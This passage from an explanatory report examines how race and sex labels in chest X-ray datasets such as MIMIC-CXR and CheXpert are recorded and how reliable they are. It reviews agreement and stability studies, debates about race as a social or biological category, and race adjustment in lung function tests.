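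Nine of the eleven codes in DICOM's list come from SNOMED CT, a dictionary of clinical terms that hospitals use in many countries. In 2023 its publisher, SNOMED International, decided to withdraw the specific race and ethnic group terms from the international edition. *Inactivation of Ethnic and Racial Group Social Context Content* says this was because countries classify people differently and no international categorization exists. Two general headings, "Ethnic group" and "Racial group", would remain, and each country could reactivate the terms it needs in its own edition. DICOM's list still had the nine codes in June 2024, so an image file could contain a race code that SNOMED no longer supports.

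### MIMIC-IV: one race per admission

MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that supplies sex and race for the Boston radiographs, stores sex once per patient but race once per admission. Its 223,452 admitted patients had 546,028 hospital stays, or about 2.4 each, and a patient's race label can change from one stay to the next. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) write in *MIMIC-IV* that they left the data uncleaned so that it would reflect a real hospital's records, and they warn users to expect some implausible values.

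In an online discussion, a user of the database described a patient who was recorded as "WHITE", "ASIAN", "OTHER" and "MULTIPLE RACE/ETHNICITY" over at least ten admissions. Someone with an Asian mother and a White father could have truthfully given all four answers on different days, or clerks could have guessed differently at different admissions. The table does not record who chose the value, so it is impossible to tell from the table which happened.

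The user asked how others handle such patients when they look for bias, and there is no obvious answer. An auditor could use the first label, the most frequent one, or the one from the admission closest to the X-ray, and each rule might put this patient in a different group. The closest admission may also be years from the X-ray, since MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and the X-rays date from 2011 to 2016. If a published audit doesn't state its rule, other researchers cannot be sure of reproducing its groups.

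Race can also seem to be missing for patients who never stayed in the hospital. Of the 364,627 people in MIMIC-IV, 141,175 (39%) came only to the emergency department and have no row in the admissions table. A separate emergency table has a race column, but a researcher who doesn't use it will find no race for these patients, even if the hospital recorded it. This may partly explain why Fan and colleagues found no race for 21% of their MIMIC-CXR patients.

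### CheXpert: race labels added later

Stanford released CheXpert in 2019 with age and sex but no race. The race labels came later, because Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) needed patients' recorded race to train models to predict race from medical images. Matthew Lungren, a Stanford radiologist on the team, oversaw the extraction of race labels for CheXpert.

Stanford AIMI then published the labels as a separate download, *CheXpert Demo Data*, so that others could check the experiment and build on it. CheXpert Plus followed in 2024. Any audit of CheXpert by race that relied on the public files therefore came after the prediction experiment.

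NIH ChestX-ray14 and most collections from outside the United States have no race field. US categories would not always be useful in the non-US collections. For example, OMB's definition of "Hispanic or Latino" includes people of Spanish culture or origin, so it would cover nearly every patient in PadChest, which comes from Alicante, Spain.

### Three races and "Unknown"

Each hospital had its own list of categories, so Gichoya and colleagues recoded them into four groups. For the three chest radiograph datasets, including a private one from Emory University in Atlanta, the result was:

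| Dataset | Patients | Asian | Black | White | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 3.6% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| CheXpert | 65,400 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 56.2% | 28.2% |
| Emory | 90,518 | 3.6% | 46.8% | 42.1% | 7.5% |

In CheXpert, the "Unknown" group has nearly six times as many patients as the Black group, and in MIMIC-CXR it is almost as large as the Black group. The article's main text does not explain who is in this group. It does say that the researchers excluded groups too small to analyze, such as Native Americans, and Hispanic patients, because the datasets recorded them in different ways.

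The CheXpert table probably still includes Hispanic patients, though, either under the race they gave or under "Unknown". Its total of 65,400 is slightly higher than the 65,240 patients in the original dataset, and the four groups add up to 28 more than that. If someone had removed all Hispanic patients from a California hospital's data, the total would almost certainly be thousands lower.

If a fifth of CheXpert's patients are Hispanic and 43.5% of them gave no race that fits the list, as in the 2020 census, about 5,700 Hispanic patients would be in the "Unknown" group, or three in ten of its members. This is a rough guess, and the true share could be well above or below it, because people may answer a clerk differently from a census form.

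The rest of the group is probably a mixture. It may include patients who declined to answer, patients whom nobody asked, and patients too ill to speak. Others may have answered clearly but chosen "Other" or more than one race, like the man with a Black mother and a White father. In MIMIC-CXR, "Unknown" might also include people whose race is recorded in a table the researchers did not use. These patients have little in common medically, so an error rate for "Unknown" would be hard to interpret.

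A dataset can have a low "Unknown" share because researchers excluded patients, not because the hospital keeps better records. Gichoya and colleagues used six other sets of images, none of which has any "Unknown" patients. One consists of chest CT scans from Stanford, whose chest X-ray dataset has an "Unknown" share of 28.2%. Every patient in the six sets is Black or White, so the researchers had presumably already dropped everyone else.

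Later studies reused these groups. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* reports the same 28.2% unknown for CheXpert and keeps only the same three races. The recoding made sense for the original experiment, which needed groups that meant roughly the same thing in several hospitals, but it is unnecessary when auditing a single hospital. Fan and colleagues kept "Hispanic/Latino" as a separate group in the Boston data, and CheXpert Plus has an ethnicity field that would allow something similar at Stanford. An auditor who uses the four groups cannot measure how well a model works for Hispanic patients.

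### Are the labels self-reported?

Gichoya and colleagues describe the race labels in all their experiments as self-reported, and they name their reliance on these labels as the most important limitation of the work. Their concern is how self-reported race relates to genetic ancestry and to how others see a person. They do not report in the main text what any of the hospitals asked, or whether staff sometimes filled in the answer themselves.

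Stanford AIMI's download page for CheXpert also calls the race labels self-reported, but it does not explain how the hospital collected them. It refers readers to the prediction study, which got the labels from Stanford. Neither source documents how race was recorded at registration, so citing both provides no more evidence than citing one.

MIMIC has slightly better documentation. The database's own dictionary for its emergency table describes race as self-reported. The MIMIC-IV overview traces the data to the hospital's record system but doesn't mention who entered race. "Self-reported" is probably accurate for most patients, but it is unlikely to be accurate for every patient who arrived by ambulance unable to speak.

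OMB's 2024 standard distinguishes self-report from three other sources of race data: a proxy who knows the person and answers for them, an observer's best judgement, and record matching, which takes the answer from an existing record. By these definitions, the race labels in MIMIC-CXR come from record matching, because researchers copied them from the hospital's files. The same is almost certainly true of CheXpert. The files may contain answers from patients, relatives and clerks, without showing which is which.

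Federal statistical surveys must document how they collected race and share that record with data users. OMB encourages the same for administrative records "whenever feasible", but a private hospital that releases X-rays has no such duty under the directive. The method matters, though a clerk's judgement is not always worse than the patient's own answer. Some commenters on the 2024 revision argued that observation measures something different, which is useful for studying discrimination based on how a person looks to others. An auditor who suspects that staff sent some patients for X-rays later than others might prefer the clerk's impression, but she cannot separate it from self-reported race in the public MIMIC and CheXpert files.

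## Studies that compare recorded labels with what patients report

Researchers can test a hospital's labels even when nobody knows who entered them. In an agreement study, they ask patients for their race or sex and compare the answers with the hospital's records. In a stability study, they compare one patient's records from different visits and count how often the label changes. Stability studies are cheaper because they don't require interviewing patients, and some cover millions of people. But if a clerk enters the wrong race at the first visit and nobody asks again, the label will stay the same and the study will miss the error.

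### Sensitivity and specificity

Klinger and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record*, surveyed 569 patients at 13 primary care clinics as part of a program to help minority and low-income smokers quit. Of these patients, 27.0% described themselves as African American, but their records listed only 20.4% as African American.

Hudson, van Staden and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, report the same comparison as a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8%. Doctors normally use these two measures for medical tests. The sensitivity of the label "Black" is the share of patients who call themselves Black and have that label in their record. Its specificity is the share of all other patients who do not have it. About 154 of the 569 patients called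 themselves African American and 415 did not, so the figures correspond to roughly

sensitivity = 109 ÷ 154 = 71%, specificity = 410 ÷ 415 = 99%.

By this arithmetic, 114 patients were recorded as Black, and 109 of them (96%, the positive predictive value) also called themselves Black. An auditor who grouped patients by these records would have a "Black" group with few people wrongly included, but it would be missing 45 of the 154 patients who call themselves Black (29%), who would be counted as White, other or unknown. The label "Hispanic" had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 99.8%, so it also missed people far more often than it was wrongly applied.

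Some of the missing patients may identify with more than one racial or ethnic group. Klinger and colleagues found that 41% of the African Americans in their survey also identified with at least one other group. If a record has room for only one race, some of these patients will be recorded as something other than African American.

### Patients with more than one race

Other agreement studies also find the most mismatches among people who choose several races. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (Proumen, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 117 patients at a hospital in Syracuse, New York. The race patients reported differed from their record in 13% of cases, and the ethnicity in 6%. All eight patients who chose more than one race had a different entry in their record, and they account for about half of the 15 race mismatches.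 The hospital's software let clerks enter several races, but some clerks may not have known this.

The survey reached fewer than half of the 241 patients selected for it. Only one refused. Nearly all the others weren't surveyed because either they or the students running the survey were unavailable. Many patients were away for procedures or scans, so the survey may have missed the kind of patient who ends up in an imaging dataset.

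*Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 561 patients at a children's hospital in Kansas City with what their caregivers reported. Caregivers gave two or more racial or ethnic identities for 27% of the children, while the records did so for 12%. For children with a single identity, the records had sensitivities of 94% to 98% for Black, Hispanic and White. Sensitivity was 55% for children who were Black and another identity, and only 33% for those who were White and another identity or Hispanic and another identity.

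Not all of these mismatches are mistakes by staff. The interviewers asked whether any other words described the child's heritage, background or ancestry. The hospital's form had a similar question, but it was under the confusing heading "Nationality", and staff sometimes skipped it. People who are asked a more thorough question will report identities that they could truthfully leave out when answering a shorter one.

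The largest agreement study used census answers instead of a new survey. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, linked the records of 5.86 million primary care patients to what their households had told the Census Bureau. The clinics had no race or ethnicity recorded for 19.3% of these patients. Among the 4.7 million patients with an entry in both sources, the two entries differed for 8.0%. About 127,000 people were recorded as multiracial in at least one source, but only 640 were recorded as multiracial in both.

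Much of this probably comes from the clinics' forms or software. About 125,000 patients were multiracial in the census data but had a single race recorded at the clinic. Of these, 86% went to practices with more than 1,000 patients and no multiracial records. If a clinic's entry counts as correct whenever it matches one of the person's races, the overall mismatch falls from 8.0% to 5.4%.

Race was also missing from the clinic's data for 18% of the patients who were White according to the census and 35% of those who were Asian. A researcher who has only the clinic's data can count the blank entries but can't tell the race of the patients they belong to.

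### Hispanic patients

*Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation* (Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues, 2016) compared what participants in two research projects reported with what admission clerks had entered at the NIH Clinical Center, the hospital that supplied the images for NIH ChestX-ray14. Ethnicity matched well, with 114 patients Hispanic by their own account and 109 in the records. Race did not match for Hispanic patients, 55 of whom called themselves White, while the hospital recorded only seven as White and 103 as "other" or "unknown". Among patients who were not Hispanic, the number of White patients was nearly the same in both sources, 84 by their own account and 86 in the records.

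The clerks could choose "Unknown" but not "Other" from their list. The result supports the guess that many of the "Unknown" patients in CheXpert are Hispanic, but the NIH patients were an unusual group, since about one in five lived outside the United States.

### Blank fields, single codes and long lists

*Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* (McAdam, Richard and colleagues, 2025) compared a US military health database with a questionnaire that 6,009 people had filled in for a COVID-19 study. It reports results separately for service members (including retirees) and for their dependents. The table counts blank entries as misses, so a low sensitivity can mean that labels are wrong or that they are missing.

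| Group, by questionnaire | Service members: sensitivity | Service members: positive predictive value | Dependents: sensitivity | Dependents: positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 96% | 35% | 88% |
| Black | 90% | 92% | 55% | 89% |
| Hispanic | 80% | 93% | 13% | 100% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 84% | 95% | 28% | 84% |

The dependents' race labels had very low sensitivity, but when a dependent had a label, it was usually right. The form used to enroll dependents has no question about race, and the database had no race recorded for about 64% of them. Among service members, American Indians and Alaska Natives had the least accurate labels of any named group, with a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 57%.

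The table leaves out people who chose several races, because the database stores only one code per person. McAdam and colleagues analyzed these people separately. Of the service members who described themselves as both White and Black, the database listed 41% as Black, 32% as "Other" and 15% as White. Most of the rest had no known race in the database. An auditor could not correct for this with a simple rule, such as counting everyone with a Black parent as Black, because the database does not show who chose several races.

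The number of racial options on a form also affects how often records match what parents report. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared records with the answers of 4,333 parents in three Michigan health systems. Race matched exactly for 41% to 78% of the children, depending on the system, and ethnicity for 65% to 95%. HealthDay's *Errors in Racial Data Likely in Electronic Medical Records* (2024) reports more mismatches where there were more racial options. If a form lists "Chinese" separately from "Asian", for example, a parent and a clerk can choose different boxes without disagreeing about the child. An audit that merges everyone into three or four groups would remove many such mismatches, so the 41% figure probably understates how often labels would match in that audit.

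### Labels that change between visits

Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, followed patients who came at least twice to emergency departments of the same Michigan hospital or health system within three years. The recorded race or ethnicity changed for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children. The adult figure seems reassuring, but it is an average dominated by White patients, whose labels hardly ever changed. Salhi and colleagues give each group's size and its share of all changes, from which one can work out a rate for each group:

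| Adult's label at first visit | Adults | Share of all changes | Adults whose label changed | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276,664 | 32.3% | about 2,230 | 0.8% |
| Multiracial | 3,260 | 17.7% | about 1,220 | 38% |
| Other | 10,223 | 22.7% | about 1,570 | 15% |
| All remaining groups | about 112,000 | 27.3% | about 1,890 | 1.7% |
| All adults | 403,587 | 100% | 6,913 | 1.7% |

Multiracial adults lost that label at more than twenty times the overall rate. They barely affect the overall rate because they make up less than 1% of the patients.

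This study often confuses readers, because a share of all changes is easy to mistake for a rate of change. The 25.8% in the article is the proportion of all label changes among children that involved patients first recorded as Black. *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?*, a University of Michigan press release, reported instead that nearly 26% of adults first registered as Black had a different label at their second visit. The journal had originally swapped the results for adults and children, which it corrected in *Error in Results* (2025).

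The actual rate for Black adults can't be much above 2%, even if every change in the "remaining groups" row was for a Black adult. The rate for Black children comes to about 5%, below the 7.0% average for all children.

Children's labels can change much more often than the labels in Michigan did. Across 42 US children's hospitals, recorded race or ethnicity changed for 18.4% of the 9.6 million patients who had at least two visits between 2010 and 2023. The rate ranged from 3% at one hospital to 55% at another. The 18.4% is not directly comparable with the 7.0% in Michigan, because a longer period gives more chances for a change and the count includes blanks that somebody later filled in. The range between hospitals is harder to explain by differences between patients, which suggests that registration practices differ a great deal and that one hospital's rate is a poor guide to another's.

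A late entry can matter even if it is correct. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues studied 5.3 million adults from the collection of primary care records that Ouyang and colleagues also used. All of them eventually had a race recorded, but the entry was late for over 73% and took at least 60 days for more than half. The dates show when the data reached the collection, so slow transfers, rather than the clinic, may explain part of the delay. Patients with late entries were older, made more visits and had more of the illnesses that the researchers checked.

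At the end of one quarter in 2018, race was available for only 59% of the 1.8 million patients in the study's main analysis. A hospital that audits a new AI model after three months could also find that race is missing for many patients. The problem should be smaller for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, because researchers collected the race labels years after most of the X-rays were taken. However, if a patient never came back, there was no later visit at which someone could record a missing race.

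### The sex field

Researchers have rarely compared recorded sex with what patients report. Most studies of race labels list patients' sex in a table of background characteristics and assume it is correct. Ouyang and colleagues could hardly have tested it, because the Census Bureau used sex, along with name, date of birth and address, to match patients to their census answers. Patients whose recorded sex differed from their census answer would have been harder to match.

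The available studies are small or indirect. At two Chicago health centers in 2014, 251 patients let researchers compare their survey answers with their records, and the recorded sex matched the patient's answer more than 80% of the time. Because sex has only two common answers, that threshold is too low to be very informative. More than half of the people surveyed did not consent to the comparison.

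The Syracuse survey is more useful. It asked for gender identity, and the answer differed from the legal sex on file for seven of the 117 patients. Six of the seven were transgender or described themselves as gender-neutral, so their files may have recorded their legal sex correctly. That leaves one unexplained mismatch among the other 111 patients. The gender identity field was much worse. It was empty for 100 patients, and two of the 17 entries were wrong.

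A check of the 227,827 radiology reports in MIMIC-CXR found conflicting mentions of the patient's sex in 421 (0.18%), as when a report begins with "a woman" and later has "he". The check compared the words in each report with one another and not with the sex column or the patient, so 0.18% is not the column's error rate. Some of the 421 are probably dictation slips about patients whose sex is recorded correctly. And if a clerk had entered the wrong sex, a radiologist who saw it on the screen might have used the wrong word throughout the report, which the check would miss.

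### How good a standard is self-report?

Studies that calculate sensitivity and specificity treat the patient's answer as the truth by convention, but people do not always give the same answer about their race. Ouyang and colleagues found that, among 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and the American Community Survey from 2019 to 2022, 5.1% had a different race or ethnicity in the two. Among those who answered more than one of the censuses of 2000, 2010 and 2020, the figure was 7.2%. A clinic whose records matched one survey exactly could therefore appear to be wrong about one patient in twenty when compared with the other.

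The researchers suggest that, of the 8.0% mismatch between clinics and the census, about five percentage points may reflect people's changing answers and about three may reflect the clinics' procedures. They warn that the two kinds of mismatch may not overlap in this way. One member of each household fills in the census form, so some of the apparent changes may come from a different person answering.

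Panel surveys avoid this problem by asking the same adults again several years later. In Agadjanian's analysis of five such surveys, summarized by Hudson and colleagues, about 4% of people who had first called themselves White or Black gave a different answer later, compared with 12% of Asian people, 20% of Hispanic people and 52% of those who had reported mixed race. People's own answers are least stable in some of the same groups whose hospital labels are worst. For multiracial patients, an agreement study may be comparing two answers that could each change. If only about 4% of Black patients change their answer, such changes cannot account for the 29% of African American smokers whose records had a different label or none.

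Answers also depend on the setting and on who is answering. McAdam and colleagues note that answers can differ between a spoken question and an online form. In Kansas City, caregivers described 18 of 96 teenagers differently from how the teenagers described themselves, though often the difference was only in wording, such as adding "Hispanic" to "Mexican". Ten more teenagers were unsure of their racial and ethnic identity. Babies cannot give a self-report for comparison.

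No one appears to have published a study comparing recorded labels with patients' own reports for MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or the other public radiograph datasets. The files have no names, so only the hospitals could contact the patients and ask them. Researchers could check whether a patient's recorded race changes between admissions in MIMIC-IV, which has a separate entry for each admission, but not in CheXpert, which has a single label per patient. Using a figure from another hospital would be risky because the results vary widely. The sensitivity of the label "Black" was 71% in the clinics for smokers, 90% among service members and 55% among their dependents, and the public files don't show which of these groups the Boston or Stanford patients most resemble.

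## The argument over race as a social or biological category

Some sociologists argue that race consists only of how people classify themselves and each other, so when a hospital's race label differs from the patient's own answer, there is no further fact about race that could show which is right. Some geneticists and doctors reply that race labels track ancestry well enough to be medically useful. An auditor who finds that a model misses more disease in patients labeled Black will look for the cause in different places depending on which view she accepts.

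### How categories come to look natural

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, describes how apartheid South Africa classified its residents. A 1950 law required the state to assign everyone to a racial group. Officials went by appearance and reputation, and some tested whether a comb or pencil would stay in a person's hair. Members of one family could end up in different groups. A person's group determined where they could live and whom they could marry. As a result, a doctor who compared the groups a generation later would have found real differences in health, many of which the classification had caused.

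US medical research adopted racial categories in an effort to include more minorities, a history the sociologist Steven Epstein tells in *Inclusion* (2007). Many clinical trials had enrolled mostly White men, and in 1993 Congress required research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include women and minorities. Researchers used the existing federal categories to decide which groups counted as minorities. *Towards the multileveled and processual conceptualisation of racialised individuals in biomedical research* quotes a 2001 NIH policy that repeated the government's description of these categories as social and political. But requiring every trial to count its patients by race makes it easy to compare the groups and then look for a biological reason for any difference.

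The sociologist Troy Duster calls this reification. *Science, Society, and Dismantling Racism* attributes it partly to the federal reporting rules and mentions BiDil, a heart failure drug that US regulators approved in 2005 only for patients who identify as Black. In the main trial, patients on BiDil were 43% less likely to die than those on a placebo. That is strong evidence that the drug works, but all 1,050 patients identified as Black, so the trial could not show that it works better for them than for anyone else. The argument that it does came from older trials, which researchers had reanalyzed by race.

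### Race as a ranked status

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race in the United States is both a social invention and a ranking, with White as the most privileged status and Black as a stigmatized one. In their account, institutions classify people by appearance, class and ancestry, and segregation then sorts them into different neighborhoods, schools and jobs. The resulting inequalities make the categories look like real differences between kinds of people. They admit that this cycle is an oversimplification.

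They also use the history of the census to show how unstable the categories are. A woman born in 1875 with one Black grandparent would have been "mulatto" in the 1880 census, "quadroon" in 1890, "Negro" in 1900, "mulatto" again in 1910 and "Negro" again in 1930. The courts were no more consistent. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he was not White, even though he was Caucasian.

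Benthall and Haynes conclude that a race column has no stable "ground truth", the machine learning term for the correct answers used to check a model. In their view, a race label records how someone classified a person at a particular time and place. They recommend storing each label with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) uses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, as its main example. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, and other researchers then argued for years about the algorithm. The race labels, which came from a Florida sheriff's office, received much less attention. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had classified people,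 and he did not know. Auditors who use MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert similarly know little about how patients' race was classified.

Race labels can still be checked without a ground truth for race. A patient either ticked "Black" on a given day or did not, and agreement studies can compare the records with that answer. But a better test would not reveal a "real" race behind it. How much people's classifications shift with their social position is less certain. Benthall and Haynes cite a study in which people's recorded race sometimes changed after they went to prison or received welfare, but other sociologists have attributed those changes to measurement error.

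### Using race labels or ignoring them

Benthall and Haynes therefore see a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn from unequal data and reproduce the inequality, but one that uses race labels, even to make its results fairer, helps to preserve an unequal ranking by treating it as an ordinary property of people.

Leaving out race can hide disparities. Without a race column, the invented audit would show only a combined miss rate of 25%, not the separate rates of 20% and 30%. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives a real example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The federal government asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local agencies often left it out, which for a time hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

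The second half is weaker when applied to audits. Benthall and Haynes show that governments have used racial categories to rank people, but they have no evidence that counting a model's errors by race strengthens the ranking. An auditor uses the label to count errors after the model has finished, so it doesn't change any patient's result, as it does when a formula takes race as an input. Readers of an audit may still mistake a gap in error rates for proof that Black patients have different lungs. Andrus and Villeneuve add that collecting the data at all carries risks, such as loss of privacy and later uses that patients never agreed to.

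Benthall and Haynes propose to avoid the dilemma by having software find the groups. It would start with yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, class and national origin, and add them up by neighborhood. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, would then find the combination of facts that varies most between neighborhoods. Each person would get a score on that combination, and a threshold would divide people into groups that replace race in the fairness calculation. An invented city with four equally large neighborhoods shows how this would work:

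| Neighborhood | Dark skin | Low income | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| East | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| South | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| West | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Skin color and income are correlated here, while birthplace varies less and independently of both. The first principal component gives equal weight to skin color and income and none to birthplace, so a person effectively gets one point for dark skin and one for a low income. A dark-skinned surgeon and a light-skinned cleaner on a low wage would both score 1, so they would always be in the same group. If a hospital treated Black patients worse whatever their income, these groups would make that difference harder for an auditor to detect.

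Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the system, but they suggest comparing its groups with ordinary race labels. A mismatch could mean that the method failed or that it detected a kind of discrimination nobody had recognized, and they give no rule for telling which. Hanna and colleagues object that race exists as a social fact, so replacing it with something similar does not address the problem. They also expect people to read the new groups as races anyway, as many customers of DNA ancestry tests do with their results.

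The method would not work for sex either, because US neighborhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender (Wang, 2025, *Identities are not Interchangeable*). Public radiograph datasets could not support the method anyway, because they contain no patient photographs or home addresses.

### Different measures of race for different questions

Hanna and colleagues would keep race but ask researchers to specify which aspect of it they mean. They adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth:

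| Measure | How to obtain it | What it may help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A form with fixed options | Disease rates, population change |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement, from appearance or conversation | Discrimination, provision of health care |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Whether people feel they face discrimination |
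| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination, provision of health care |

Roth's list also included ancestry, but Hanna and colleagues left it out because many geneticists and sociologists object to calling ancestry "race". An auditor still has to consider ancestry, since some explanations for a gap involve inherited disease.

An auditor might suspect that radiologists read Black patients' X-rays less carefully, which could also affect a model trained on the radiologists' reports. To test this, she needs to know what race the radiologist thought the patient was. Radiologists often don't meet the patient, so they would have to infer race from a name, a note that the patient needs an interpreter, or the hospital record on the screen. If they looked at the record, the recorded label is the right one for this question even if the patient would reject it.

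The best measure of race for studying access to care depends on where the obstacle is. If triage nurses make Black patients wait longer, observed race matters, and a nurse's impression could differ from the race on the registration form. Reflected race fits better if patients put off going to the hospital because they expect bad treatment. Distance, insurance and working hours can also delay a scan, and an auditor could measure those directly if the dataset recorded them. CheXpert Plus records insurance type, but none of the public files shows how long a patient waited.

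For inherited diseases, ancestry is more useful than race, and a genetic test is better still. Sickle cell disease can damage the lungs, and the gene variant that causes it is common in parts of Africa, the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. A group defined by the label "Black" would leave out Greek or Indian patients with the disease and include many people whose ancestors came from parts of Africa where the variant is rare.

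Even a single measure of race can vary with the observer. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four collections of face photographs that use the same four racial categories, which annotators had assigned by looking. They trained a classifier on each collection and ran all the classifiers on the same faces. The classifications matched closely for some people and differed for others. Among people labelled White, they were most consistent for those with blond hair. Each collection had its own rules for assigning people to the same named categories.

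### Race as a proxy for ancestry

Risch, Burchard and colleagues (2002) defend the opposing view in *Categorization of humans in biomedical research*. They argue that population genetics supports dividing humans into five major groups: Africans, Caucasians, Pacific Islanders, East Asians and Native Americans. They "strongly" support the continued use of self-identified race and ethnicity in medical research, rather than ignoring the labels or replacing them with genetic clusters. Burchard and other colleagues made the case again a year later. According to the summary in *In the Literature* (2003), they argued that disease rates and drug responses differ between racial groups, and that researchers who refuse to study genetic differences between the groups will miss some of the causes.

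Defenders of the biological view have good examples. Factor V Leiden, a gene variant that makes blood clots more likely, occurs in about 5% of White people but at most 1% of Africans and East Asians. These clots can travel to the lungs, so the variant is relevant to chest imaging. Self-identified race can also match genetic clusters very closely. Why Evolution Is True's *Once again* (2022), a blog post defending that view, quotes a US study in which the two differed for only five of 3,636 people, or 0.14%.

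The usual reply is that most genetic variation lies within racial groups. *Patterns of Human Diversity, within and among Continents* gives the classic estimate that about 85% of human genetic diversity is between members of the same population and about 10% is between continents. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) analyzed the genomes of 230,016 Americans and found that 93.4% of the variation was within groups defined by self-identified race and ethnicity.

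These results look incompatible with a mismatch of 0.14%, but they aren't. Take a gene variant that 60% of one group and 40% of another carry. If the groups are equally large, the variance of a yes-or-no trait is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who have it:

total variance = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

variance within each group = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

So 96% of the variation is within the groups. A guess at a person's group from this one variant would be right only 60% of the time. With 100 independent variants like it, people in the first group carry 60 on average and people in the second carry 40, with a standard deviation of about 5. Assigning anyone with more than 50 to the first group and everyone else to the second would then be right about 98% of the time, and with 400 variants a similar rule would almost always be right. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards made this point in 2003 against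 the claim that large variation within groups makes racial classification meaningless.

A race label can predict a person's genetic cluster almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether they carry any single variant, and the risk of a particular disease often depends on one variant or a few. Nineteen out of twenty White patients don't have factor V Leiden, so a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has it should order the test. The label is more useful for deciding where to look for variants, which is closer to what Risch and Burchard had in mind.

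The clusters are also less distinct than a low mismatch rate suggests. Gouveia and colleagues found gradients between groups in the same national project where earlier researchers had seen separate clusters. They attribute the earlier picture partly to a popular plotting method that can exaggerate gaps between groups. Black participants had 83% African ancestry on average, but about 1% had at least half European ancestry. Hispanic participants averaged 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, but these shares varied widely by state. Their average African ancestry was 31.5% in New York and 5.4% in California, so an auditor comparing "Hispanic" patients from hospitals in those two states would be comparing groups with quite different ancestry on average.

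Averages for whole continents can also hide differences within them. In the same study, West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index, even after the researchers adjusted for social and environmental factors. A single "Black" category would combine these two ancestries, even though body size affects how an X-ray looks.

According to a summary by CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics, the National Academies report *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) advises against using race as a proxy for human genetic variation and offers a decision tree for choosing descriptors that suit each type of study. The National Academies' press release adds that researchers should measure environmental factors directly instead of using race to stand in for them. In radiology, this would mean recording smoking, air pollution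 and time to diagnosis, most of which the public datasets lack.

The advice is for genetics and doesn't rule out race labels in a study of unequal treatment. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* requires authors to explain how they determined a participant's race, including whether it was self-reported, according to *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* The journal also considers reporting race important for studying health inequities. In *Race and Genomics*, Cooper, Kaufman and Ward (2003), who opposed Burchard in the debate, describe race as a mixture of social and biological ingredients in varying proportions. An auditor who has only the label can't tell how much each ingredient contributes to a gap between groups. AI models can predict recorded race from chest X-rays, but this alone doesn't show that they are detecting ancestry.

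### Race adjustment in lung function tests

Lung function tests show what can happen when medicine treats a social label as biology. The patient blows into a spirometer, which measures the volume of air, and software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. For decades, software in the United States also adjusted for race, commonly setting the expected lung capacity of Black patients 10% to 15% below that of White patients.

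Lundy Braun traces the practice of correcting lung measurements for race to slavery in *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014). Samuel Cartwright, a Southern doctor and slaveholder, reported in the 1850s that Black people's lungs held about 20% less air, and he used the supposed deficit to argue that forced labor was good for them. A large study of Union soldiers, published in 1869, also found lower capacity in Black men but took little account of how they had lived. Later researchers cited these results, and the correction eventually became part of the spirometer's software.

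Many later studies have also found a difference in the averages, so the main dispute is over its cause. Black Americans have on average shorter trunks for their height, which explains part of the difference, and poverty, polluted air and illness in childhood may explain more. A race-specific formula counts any damage from pollution as normal, but removing race from the formula could make healthy people look ill if the difference comes from body proportions.

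In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main US body for lung specialists, recommended a single race-neutral formula based on an average across groups. Rounded, invented figures show what the switch does to two men of the same age and height, one of whom can blow out 3.6 liters and the other 3.9:

| Formula | Expected volume | Man with 3.6 liters | Man with 3.9 liters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.0 liters | 72% of expected | 78% of expected |
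| Black | 4.3 liters | 84% of expected | 91% of expected |
| Race-neutral | 4.6 liters | 78% of expected | 85% of expected |

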